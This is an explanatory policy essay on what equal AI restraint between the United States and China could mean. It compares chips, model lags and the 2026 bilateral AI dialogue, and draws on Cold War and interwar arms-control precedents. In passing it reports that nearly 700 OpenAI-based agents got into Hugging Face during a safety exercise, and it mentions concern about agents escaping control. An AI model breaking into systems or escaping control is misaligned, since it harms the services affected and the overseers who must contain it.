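# Defining equivalent AI restraint between the United States and China

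## What the United States and China each hold, and what has been agreed so far

AI restraint is a commitment by a government or company to slow, limit or stop the development of more capable AI. Researchers and campaigners have proposed that the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable systems, restrain themselves together, since neither government wants to hold back while the other continues. The simplest version would set the same numerical limit for both, but the two countries start from different positions. American companies own many more advanced chips and build the best models. Chinese companies are some months behind, have less computing power, and release many of their best models for anyone to download for free.

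The same rule can therefore burden the two countries differently. If both governments banned training runs larger than the largest a Chinese company can manage, that company would carry on as before, while its American rival would give up the larger runs for which it has already bought the chips. If both governments instead banned companies from publishing advanced models for free download, an American company that sells access to a private model would lose almost nothing, while a Chinese company would lose one of its main ways of winning users abroad. Whether either rule is equal depends first on what each country has, and then on what one decides to measure.

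### Terms

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the model predicts its training data well, then run the finished model to answer users. Both jobs need specialised chips. Compute is the computing power a developer has for these jobs, and people measure it either in chips or in arithmetic operations, each of which is called a FLOP. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second completes about 8.6 × 10²¹ in 100 days of continuous use, and ten thousand such chips complete 8.6 × 10²⁵. The same letters often stand for operations per second, which is a speed, and writers do not always distinguish the two.

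A frontier model is one at or near the best that anyone has built at the time, so the models that qualify change as better ones are built. Training one also takes more compute each year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, puts the growth at 4.2 times a year since 2018.

Most American companies keep the weights of their frontier models on their own servers and sell access. A developer can instead release a model with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. Once released, the weights cannot be recalled. Capabilities can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and gains part of its skill without using all the compute that went into it. Keeping weights private does not fully prevent distillation, because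 it requires only the stronger model's outputs.

A pause is a commitment to stop a named kind of AI development for a time. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November 2026 that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* responds to fears of a one-sided halt by pointing out that the campaign group Pause AI asks for an international pause under a treaty that China signs too. A cap is an upper limit on a measured quantity, such as FLOP per training run or a model's score on a test of dangerous skills. Pacing means delaying when developers build models above a given capability, without necessarily stopping them. "Leader" and "follower" refer only to whose best models are ahead. The United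 States is currently the leader, and China is the follower, some months behind.

### Chips and computing power

The American advantage in compute comes from having better chips and many more of them. McGuire compared the product plans published in 2025 by Nvidia, the dominant American designer of AI chips, and Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. The best American chip was then about five times as fast at arithmetic as Huawei's best, and the ratio will reach seventeen in the second half of 2027 if both companies keep to their plans. Under Huawei's plan, its 2026 chips would be slower than the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025.

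McGuire attributes this to export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has barred the sale of its most capable AI chips to China. American rules also stop Chinese chip designers from using foreign factories such as those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. The United States and its allies restrict the sale of the machines China would need to equip its own factories. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has not advanced beyond a process that Nvidia last used for a 2020 chip.

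Another comparison looks kinder to Huawei. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, concluded that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100. The H100 is an older chip than the ones behind the factor of five, so both figures can be right. (McGuire elsewhere turns the same result into an H100 that is "60 percent better", which is not quite the same thing: 60 percent as good means that the other chip is about two-thirds better.)

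Estimates of quantity are less precise. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans gave figures of 300,000 to 400,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce the processor parts for as many as 1.5 million chips but finish only 200,000 to 300,000, because it lacked enough of the fast memory that each chip needs. Nvidia's chief executive put his own company's output at four to five million. McGuire multiplies the number of chips by their speed and finds that Huawei produces less than 3 percent as much computing power as Nvidia at the upper end of the public estimates, and about 5 percent if those estimates are doubled. In both cases, he projects that the share will fall to 1 or 2 percent by 2027. McGuire argues for keeping the export controls, but his finding that Huawei produces far less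 than Nvidia does not depend on an exact count, since it holds even when Huawei's estimated output is doubled.

A post on Astral Codex Ten estimates that the United States has ten times as much AI compute as China. It also cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggles chips into China, and about twice as much if Washington permits large sales of a strong chip then under discussion.

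| What the estimate compares | Period | Chinese figure if the American one is 100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI compute in each country | 2025 | 10 | Astral Codex Ten |
| New compute, no smuggling | 2026, projected | 3 | Astral Codex Ten |
| New compute, smuggling at its usual rate | 2026, projected | 10 | Astral Codex Ten |
| New compute, large legal chip sales | 2026, projected | 50 to 60 | Astral Codex Ten |
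| Huawei's output against Nvidia's | 2025 | under 3 to 5 | McGuire |
| Huawei's output against Nvidia's | 2027, projected | 1 to 2 | McGuire |

The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. A count of the total stock includes chips that Chinese companies bought before the export controls, which a count of yearly additions leaves out. The comparison of Huawei with Nvidia omits smuggled and licensed chips and every smaller Chinese maker. It also counts Nvidia's worldwide sales as American and omits chips that American companies such as Google design for themselves. Rented compute is hard to include in any of these counts, because a Chinese developer can train a model on American chips in a data centre abroad without owning them. The Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals in November 2026.

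U.S. export policy can also shift the ratio. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of the H200, a chip with over six times the processing power of the best one Nvidia could previously sell there. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would amount to about 9 percent of all the computing power Nvidia makes that year, and would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Adding Huawei's output, even on the generous assumption, would bring China's share to roughly 13 percent of Nvidia's total.

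Sales on that scale do not seem to have followed. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, but that he saw "a paucity of orders" as they tried to build their own. He added that they were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent speaks for the government that runs the controls, so his remark is weak evidence about Chinese chips and somewhat better evidence about orders, which pass through American licensing. The table has no row for China's compute at the end of 2026, and the 2025 estimate of a tenth is best read as an order of magnitude.

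### How far behind the models are

Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in chips would suggest. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the lag at about four months for open models. The UK's AI Security Institute puts it at four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Neither figure covers everything a model can do, and Chinese models could be close behind in one skill and far behind in another.

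Compute alone would suggest a longer gap. If frontier training runs grow by a factor of 4.2 each year, and both countries put the same share of their chips into their largest run, a country with a tenth of the compute reaches a run of any given size about 19 months after the leader. Astral Codex Ten similarly estimates that the tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years. President Donald Trump claimed a lead of a year or more in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though he was making a political point rather than reporting a measurement.

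Several things could explain why the measured lag is shorter. Astral Codex Ten argues that most advances in one country soon reach the other through publication or theft, and finds no strong evidence that Chinese developers get more out of each chip. Distillation lets the follower get some of the leader's results without needing the leader's compute. American companies also spend much of their compute on serving customers, so a tenfold advantage in chips need not mean a tenfold advantage in the largest training run. How much each of these contributes is uncertain, but it matters for any agreement, because a limit on chips does not stop distillation from keeping the lag short.

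Chinese developers publish many of their best models as open weights, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. The Chinese government can also steer its companies more directly than the US government can. For example, it blocked imports of Nvidia's H20, a deliberately weakened chip that McGuire thinks Chinese developers badly needed.

The two countries may want different things from AI. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts a manageable gap in models for about ten years while its domestic chipmaking catches up, and tries to win by putting AI to use in factories, drones and robots sooner than the United States does. If this description is right, China cares less than the United States about who builds the best model, and would lose less from a limit on building them. McGuire, however, reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly named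 access to compute as its biggest constraint, so it presumably wants to build larger models than it can.

### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. At their May summit they discussed how to regulate it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in the state-run Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

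The main commitments date from Xi's state visit to Washington on 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own text. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for communicating about SI incidents. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) largely reprints the fact sheet. The seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the same purpose and channel but uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI". The ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as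 soon as possible.

The White House listed as a separate result that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list has no such item. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked about it, said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The disagreement is slight, but the two governments have not yet agreed on a name for what they would be limiting.

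Bessent has since suggested that the dialogue could deal with AI agents that escape control and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned in the speech that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing testing methods is useful preparation for a cap on tested capability, since a cap needs a test that both sides trust, but it does not oblige anyone to run the tests or act on the results.

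The incident channel needs more work before it can operate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Such an incident had already happened that year, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo argued that before either government can warn the other about such an incident, it must require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on how serious an incident has to be. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on severe physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. McGuire doubted that the relationship would allow much more than the September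 results. He said China is behind but close enough to believe that it can catch up.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, beside the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC). Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to keep it under human control at all times, according to Global Times (2026), citing the official news agency Xinhua. Bessent said on American television the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

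That statement rests on Bessent's word, since VOA found that it appeared in no written text after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version extends this to a wider class of operations. He did not say which operations count as major, or whether a commander must confirm every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

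None of this limits AI development. Nothing the two governments have published contains a cap, a pause, a threshold for stopping or a right to inspect, and the understanding on military decisions covers how armies use AI, not how capable AI systems may become. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and at the APEC summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he added that "we have to be careful".

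The next opportunity for a change is the G20 summit near Miami, where the two presidents expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. The summit is on 14 and 15 December, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026), a Slovak news agency report of 27 November. Officials have announced a mostly trade agenda: final approval of tariff cuts on about 30 billion dollars of goods in each direction, and the future of a tariff truce.

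### A simplified case

The worked examples from here on use round numbers, which are simplifications rather than measurements. The leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 15, and the follower's best models match the leader's after six months. The follower's 15 units are somewhat above the 2025 estimate of 10 for the whole Chinese stock, to allow for rented and licensed chips, but far below the 50 or 60 that large legal sales might have produced. The six-month lag is within the UK institute's range for cyber tasks and longer than Epoch AI's figure for open models.

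The six-month lag is shorter than the ratio of compute alone would imply. With compute for frontier training runs growing 4.2 times a year, a follower with 15 units against 100 would trail by about 16 months if only chips mattered, so the case assumes that methods, distilled skills or better use of chips make up the difference. It also keeps the ratio constant, although McGuire expects the gap in chips to widen. And it treats each country as a single developer with one pool of chips, whereas in China Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and several smaller companies would have to share the 15 units.

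## Five meanings of equal restraint

Suppose the leader, with 100 units of compute, and the follower, with 15, agree to restrain themselves equally. This could mean at least five things. Under a common ceiling, both sides accept the same limit. In an equal amount cut, both give up the same quantity, and in a proportional cut, they give up the same percentage. Equal loss means that each side loses as much as the other, compared with what it would have had without the agreement. Equal security means that if one side breaks the agreement, the other is no worse off than if there had never been one.

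A reliable count of chips is enough to work out a ceiling or a cut. Equal cost also requires a judgement of what the chips were worth to each side, and equal security requires a judgement of what would happen if one side cheated. Governments have argued over all of these ideas before, when discussing limits on soldiers, battleships, missiles and ozone-destroying chemicals.

### Common ceilings and equal cuts

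If the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 15, a ceiling of 50 takes half of the leader's compute and none of the follower's. The follower could even add 35 units before reaching the limit, if it could get the chips. A ceiling of 10 binds both, but the leader gives up 90 units and the follower 5. At any ceiling of 15 or less, the leader gives up 85 units more than the follower, which is the difference they started with.

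Cutting equal amounts of compute favours the leader. If the leader has 100 units and the follower has 15, a cut of 15 units each leaves the leader with 85 and the follower with none. Even a cut of 5 units each, which leaves 95 and 10, raises the leader's advantage from 6.7 times the follower's compute to 9.5 times.

US-led NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated over this choice for more than fifteen years. Their talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions opened in Vienna in October 1973 and covered troops in seven Central European countries. A CIA memo from August 1974, *Current Issues in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction (MBFR) Negotiations*, put ground troops there at 791,000 for NATO and 952,000 for the Pact. NATO wanted a common ceiling, for instance 700,000 each, while the Pact wanted both sides to cut by equal numbers or equal percentages.

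On those figures, NATO's ceiling would have removed 91,000 of its own soldiers and 252,000 of the Pact's. The Pact's counter-offer began with 20,000 troops from each alliance and went on to a 15 percent cut by every country, according to FAS's *CFE Chronology*, from the Federation of American Scientists. Twenty thousand each would have left 771,000 facing 932,000, with the gap of 161,000 intact. A 15 percent cut on its own would have narrowed the gap to about 137,000 and kept the ratio. (The CIA memo treats both of the Pact's formulas as preserving the ratio. Strictly, only the percentage does. Equal numbers tilt it slightly towards the larger side.)

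According to the memo, some agreement was "both possible and likely". Two years later, the talks ran into a dispute over how many ground troops the Pact had. FAS records that the Pact declared 815,000 in June 1976, while NATO estimated 956,000, and that the two sides never resolved the difference.

The dispute over troop numbers mattered far more for a common ceiling than for an equal percentage cut. Under a ceiling of 700,000, the Pact would have had to withdraw 115,000 soldiers by its own count and 256,000 by NATO's, a difference of 141,000. Under a 15 percent cut, it would have had to withdraw about 122,000 or 143,000, a difference of only 21,000. The Pact's count also made its own proposal look fairer. At 815,000 troops, its force was only 3 percent larger than NATO's had been in the CIA's figures, and when two forces are nearly the same size, an equal percentage cut and a common ceiling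 have nearly the same effect. This is discouraging for AI, because public estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip output differ by a factor of two, while the two counts of Pact troops differed by about a sixth.

In December 1985 NATO tried to get round the problem by offering to postpone agreement on the totals and begin with withdrawals of 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet troops, with 30 inspections a year. Inspectors can watch soldiers leave without knowing how many were there to begin with. The Pact had already accepted unequal first steps in 1980, when it proposed that 20,000 Soviet and 13,000 American troops leave. The talks still closed without agreement on 2 February 1989, as a British minister told Parliament the next day (Hansard, 1989).

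The argument ended because Moscow changed its position. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, conceded that the side with more forces should cut more, according to a history of the later treaty published by FAS, and in May 1989 the Pact proposed equal levels. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe followed in November 1990. It set the same limits for each group of countries, including 20,000 tanks and 6,800 combat aircraft. NATO had to cut very little and the East a great deal, according to *Conventional forces treaty buries cold war*, an article from the time.

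The common ceiling may not deserve much credit for this, because the larger side seems no longer to have wanted the forces above it. Gorbachev had already announced in December 1988 that he would cut 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return, and communist governments fell across Eastern Europe during the negotiations. An American company that has just bought its chips is in a different position, since it presumably still wants to use them.

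Before signing, the Soviet Union also reduced the amount of equipment it would have to destroy by moving 57,300 items east of the Ural mountains, outside the area the treaty covered. After NATO objected, it agreed to destroy at least 14,500 of them. A limit on chips inside each country would leave a similar loophole for chips rented abroad.

### Equal at zero

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987, avoided the choice between ceilings and percentages by setting the limit at zero. Both countries had to eliminate every missile with a range of about 300 to 3,500 miles. That meant 846 American missile systems and 1,846 Soviet ones, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a summary on the reference site Atomic Archive. FAS gives the same totals from the inspection record. Each country sent inspectors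 to watch the other destroy its missiles.

A limit of zero is both a common ceiling and a proportional cut of 100 percent, so a negotiator who favoured either rule could accept it. It fails only the equal amount rule, because one side gives up exactly a thousand more missiles than the other. Zero is also simpler to police than any other limit, because a single missile found after the deadline is a violation, however many there were before.

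A pause is closer to the INF model, since it sets a limit of zero on one named activity, and nobody proposes that the United States and China own no chips. If the two sides ban any training run that needs more than 10 units of compute, both end up with zero such runs, so their end points are equal. But if the leader could have used up to 100 units and the follower only 15, the leader gives up far more, as the Soviet Union did in 1987. The Soviet decision to agree at least shows that a government with more of something will sometimes destroy more of it.

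### Proportional cuts

A 30 percent cut leaves the leader with 70 units and the follower with 10.5. The leader still has 6.7 times as much, but the gap shrinks from 85 units to 59.5.

There is a mathematical case for calling this fair. Assume that capability grows with the logarithm of compute, so that every doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability, however much one had before. Capability is then a + b ln C, where C is compute and a and b are constants. A side that goes from C to 0.7C loses

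b ln C − b ln (0.7C) = −b ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36b.

The answer does not depend on C, so the leader and the follower lose the same amount of capability. If compute for frontier training runs grows by a factor of 4.2 each year, a 30 percent cut delays either side by ln(1/0.7) / ln(4.2), or about a quarter of a year.

This result depends entirely on the assumption that capability rises with the logarithm of compute. If capability rose in a straight line with compute, the leader's would fall by 30 and the follower's by 4.5. If it rose with the square root of compute, the leader's would fall by 1.63 and the follower's by 0.63. Thresholds can make the follower lose more than the leader. If a valuable skill appears only in models trained with at least 12 units of compute, the leader, at 70, keeps the skill and the follower, at 10.5, loses it, though each gave up the same percentage of its compute.

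The formula's constants may also differ between the two sides. If the follower is only six months behind partly because it distills the leader's models, the leader's cut slows the follower too, and the follower loses more than the formula accounts for.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that limits chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, made proportional cuts the ordinary rule. Each country first froze its consumption of the main group, which includes the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans, at its own 1986 level (*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, Article 2A). The original timetable then lowered the limit to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 (*Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, older wording). A country that had used 100 units would go down to 80, and one that had used 15 would go down to 12. Countries had to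 agree only on how much each had used in one past year, not on how much each ought to use. The drawback is that heavy users may keep using more than others.

A freeze has the same drawback, since it is a proportional cut of zero percent. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement that froze their strategic ballistic missiles at that year's levels for five years, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Senator Henry Jackson objected that this gave the Soviet Union 2,130 missile launchers to America's 1,710, a quarter more. A Baltimore Sun editorial in the Congressional Record (1972) gives these figures and reports that the administration backed Jackson's proposal to make equal numbers of launchers a goal of the next round of talks.

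Congress attached Jackson's amendment to its resolution approving the freeze (*Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement* (1973) reproduces the law). The amendment asked the President to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to levels inferior to the Soviet Union's. "Not inferior" is a weaker demand than "equal" because it also allows a country to have more than its rival. But if both countries insist on not being inferior, only equal numbers can satisfy them. If each had been limited to 1,710 launchers, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap 420 and the United States none.

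The United States therefore made equal numbers of delivery vehicles one of its main aims when the next talks opened in November 1972, according to the official narrative accompanying the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. The resulting 1979 treaty, SALT II, allowed each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads (*Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*).

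The equal ceilings in SALT II did not settle the argument either. In *The United States and SALT* (1979), a recorded broadcast debate in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, one side welcomes them. The critics reply that the treaty "only appears to be equal" and falls short of Jackson's amendment, pointing to Soviet modernisation and to delayed or cancelled American programmes. The United States never ratified the treaty. Both governments said they would keep to it if the other did, but Washington dropped that commitment in 1986. Equal numbers did not satisfy Jackson's followers, who had moved on to comparing quality. A common limit on chips would face the same complaint as long as the best American chip is several times faster than Huawei's.

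### Equal cost and the grace period

Equal cost compares what each side has under a restraint with what it would have had otherwise. Suppose a freeze holds the leader at 100 and the follower at 15. Neither side loses anything it already has. But if the leader would have reached 150 within a year and the follower 45, the leader gives up a third of what it would have had and the follower two-thirds. Under a different forecast, in which the follower cannot get chips and would have stayed at 15, the follower gives up nothing.

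Britain's conduct at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 shows how much the forecast can matter. The Japanese delegation put the existing naval strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147, 100 and 70.5. By those figures, Britain gave up nearly a third of its relative strength when it accepted parity with the United States. The historian Tadashi Nakatani explains in *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, that the worst outcome for Britain was a continued building race in which it could only come third. The treaty therefore left Britain in a weaker position than it already held, but a better one than it expected from a race.

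Only the British government knew how likely it thought that outcome was, and this kind of private knowledge is the main difficulty with equal cost. A government's estimate of its own loss depends on secret plans, company forecasts and what it thinks AI will be worth. The other side cannot check that estimate, and each side has a reason to inflate its own.

A small calculation shows the incentive to exaggerate. The two sides agree to give up a total of 25 units and to share the loss equally. Each unit is really worth 1 to the leader and 4 to the follower, perhaps because the follower has so few. The leader should then give up 20 and the follower 5, so that each loses 20. But if the follower claims that a unit is worth 8 to it, the formula assigns about 22 units to the leader and 3 to the follower, whose real loss falls from 20 to about 11. The leader can respond by claiming that its own units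 are worth 2, which restores the 20-5 split. Once both have exaggerated, neither can tell how close the result is to a fair one, and a government that told the truth would do worst. Negotiators in Vienna could not agree even on the number of soldiers in Central Europe, which is much easier to establish than how much a government values what it gives up.

Negotiators can sometimes replace the private figure with a public one. The Montreal Protocol did this for developing countries, which used little of the restricted chemicals and expected to need more. Under the original wording of Article 5, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year could comply ten years later than everyone else, provided it stayed below that level during the delay (United Nations Environment Programme [UNEP], *Article 5*). A developing country qualified by its low consumption, without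 having to prove how much a cut would hurt it. An amended version kept the ten-year delay and set 1 January 1999 as the last date for qualifying (UNEP).

The interim limit was itself a common ceiling, but it was set per person, so it allowed a country of a billion people 300,000 tonnes a year. "The same number for both sides" can therefore permit different totals. A per-person ceiling on compute, for example, would entitle China, with roughly four times the American population, to about four times as many chips as the United States.

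In the worked case, suppose both sides owe a 30 percent cut. The leader makes it at once, while the follower may wait and grow from 15 units to 25 in the meantime. If the follower's cut is measured from the original 15, it ends at 10.5, and the grace period has only postponed the cut. If the cut is measured from 25, the follower ends at 17.5, which is more than it had at the start. The percentage and the delay are the same in both versions, so the date of the baseline determines whether the follower ends below its starting level. Article 5 raised this issue because it let a developing country calculate its later obligations from an average of its own annual consumption.

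A grace period is useful only when the rule would otherwise bind the follower. A follower with 15 units under a ceiling of 50 has nothing to postpone. The ten-year grace period in the ozone agreement would also be too long for AI. Frontier training runs double in size about every six months, so a follower exempt for ten years would pass any limit in use today long before its obligation began. The ozone layer could tolerate modest late consumption by small users because the damage came from the total. But if the parties fear a single very capable system, one exempt developer may be enough to build it. A grace period for AI would therefore need to be short, or come with an interim cap low enough to keep the exempt side from reaching dangerous capabilities.

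### Equal security

A strict standard of equal security leaves little room for cuts of any size. Suppose both sides cut 30 percent and store the surplus chips. If the follower secretly takes its chips back, it has 15 units to the leader's 70, and the leader's advantage falls from 6.7 times to 4.7. If the leader cheats instead, it has 100 units to the follower's 10.5, and its advantage rises to 9.5 times. In either case, the side that keeps its word is worse off than it was without the agreement, at least until it discovers the cheating and recovers.

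So the two sides would have to settle for exposure that is short and equal, and its length depends on how fast each side can rebuild. Suppose the chips were destroyed rather than stored, and the leader, with its better suppliers, could replace 10 units a month while the follower could replace half a unit. The leader would recover its lost 30 units in three months, but the follower would need nine months to recover 4.5. For the follower to recover in three months as well, the agreement could take only 1.5 units from it. The leader would then have 70 units after a 30 percent cut, and the follower 13.5 after a 10 percent cut. These replacement rates are invented, but whenever one side can rebuild faster than the other, equal exposure requires unequal cuts.

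At sea, the corresponding difference was geography. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the replacement tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. The treaty applied the same ratio to aircraft carriers, with limits of 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan, according to the text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

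According to a November 1921 telegram in the State Department's records, Japan had publicly asked for a little more than 60 percent of the American figure "because of her geographical position". Its navy calculated that it needed at least 70 percent of the American fleet to win a war in the western Pacific, close to its own ports. Nakatani writes that the American navy had reached much the same figure, which is why the American delegation insisted on 60.

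Both navies thus agreed that Japan could match the United States near home with fewer ships. They disagreed over the last ten percentage points of the ratio, which each thought could decide a war. The principle of equal security implied that the numbers should differ, but not by how much. A proportional cut would not have settled the dispute either. By Japan's count, it already had 70.5 percent of American strength, so a proportional cut would have given it the ratio it wanted and Washington refused.

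Japan accepted 60 percent in exchange for limits on Pacific bases. In Article XIX the three powers agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, with Hawaii among the exceptions. An American fleet sailing towards Japan would have fewer places to refuel and repair, so the clause restored some of the security Japan had lost under the ratio. Nakatani describes it as compensation that the chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, won for the lower ratio. Kato also had to overrule his own naval officers, citing Japan's finances and its relations with the United States.

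The bargain held for over a decade. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. In reply, the US State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) contrasted "equality of armament" with "equality of security" and defended the second. At a naval conference in London a year later, Japan proposed a common upper limit for all the powers, low enough that Japan would also have to make substantial reductions.

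Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, rejected Japan's demand for parity in January 1936. He argued that equal security could only mean that each country was superior in its own waters. That depended on distances, coastlines, outlying possessions, and air and land forces as well as ships, and these "necessarily dictate unequal navies". The United States instead offered an all-round proportional reduction. In May, Davis told a Senate committee that Japan wanted to change the 5-5-3 ratio to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5, and that parity in ships would have given Japan superiority at sea (Davis 1936, *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). Britain also rejected parity, arguing that a power with worldwide responsibilities needs more ships than one that can keep its fleet at home (*Impasse Reached*, in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers). According to another report in Papers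 Past, Japan's spokesman blamed the other powers for refusing equality and said that Japan did not intend to build up to the British and American level.

Davis was right that equal fleets do not make countries equally safe. He was less convincing when he said that the existing ratios had provided equal security "as nearly as is humanly possible", because his own government had chosen 60 percent to keep Japan below the level at which both navies thought it could win. Perhaps 60 percent was still enough for Japan to defend itself, but that was the judgement of the country with the larger fleet, and by the 1930s Japan no longer accepted it.

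### Why the five rules conflict

The table below applies each rule to the worked case. The second equal cost row uses the honest valuations from the example above, and the equal security row uses the invented replacement rates.

| Rule | Terms | Leader keeps | Follower keeps | Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | | 100 | 15 | 6.7 |
| Common ceiling | 50 units | 50 | 15 | 3.3 |
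| Equal amount cut | 5 units each | 95 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Equal amount cut | 15 units each | 85 | 0 | no finite multiple |
| Proportional cut | 30 percent | 70 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Equal cost | capability follows the logarithm of compute | 70 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Equal cost | a unit costs the follower four times as much | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| Equal security | both recover in three months | 70 | 13.5 | 5.2 |

Better bargaining would not make the rows agree. Suppose the leader holds L units and the follower holds F, with L > F > 0. A ceiling C below L requires the leader to cut L − C. The follower must cut F − C, or nothing if it is already under the ceiling, and either amount is smaller than L − C. A ceiling that requires any cut therefore cannot be an equal amount cut. It also requires a larger percentage cut from the leader than from the follower, unless C is zero. An equal amount cut always requires a larger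 percentage cut from the follower, 6.7 times as large in the worked case. The three rules about quantities can agree in pairs only at the extremes. If neither side cuts anything, the amounts and percentages are both equal. If both sides go to zero, as in the INF Treaty, they meet the same ceiling and cut the same percentage, but they cut different amounts.

Equal cost and equal security are more flexible, and each can coincide with one of the other rules under the right conditions. If a unit of compute were worth the same to both sides, equal cost would mean equal amounts. If capability follows the logarithm of compute and both sides value capability alike, equal cost means equal percentages. But equal cost and equal security can require different cuts. In the worked case, the follower would cut to 10.5 units under equal cost, based on the logarithm, but only to 13.5 under equal security,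 based on recovery times. Unless the two sides start level, a negotiator who promises an agreement that is equal in every sense is promising something arithmetically impossible.

A government can therefore nearly always find a defensible rule that suits it, and the United States has favored different rules depending on whether it was ahead. In 1936, with a larger fleet than Japan's, it rejected a common ceiling and offered a proportional cut. In 1972, when the United States had fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union, Congress refused to accept a freeze as a lasting arrangement and asked for parity. In the Vienna talks, where the Warsaw Pact had more soldiers, the United States and its allies held to a common ceiling throughout. A declassified NATO (1973) paper gives the aim as approximate parity through a common manpower ceiling, and a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library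 (1987) still called for reductions "to equal levels". The Soviet side, with the larger army, preferred equal cuts until Gorbachev dropped that position, and Japan, with the smaller navy, asked for a common ceiling.

Each of these governments may have believed its own argument, but the pattern still suggests the likely opening positions on AI. The side with 100 units will probably find proportional cuts reasonable, and the side with 15 will probably prefer a single limit for everyone, ideally above 15.

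## What the same pause costs a leader and a follower

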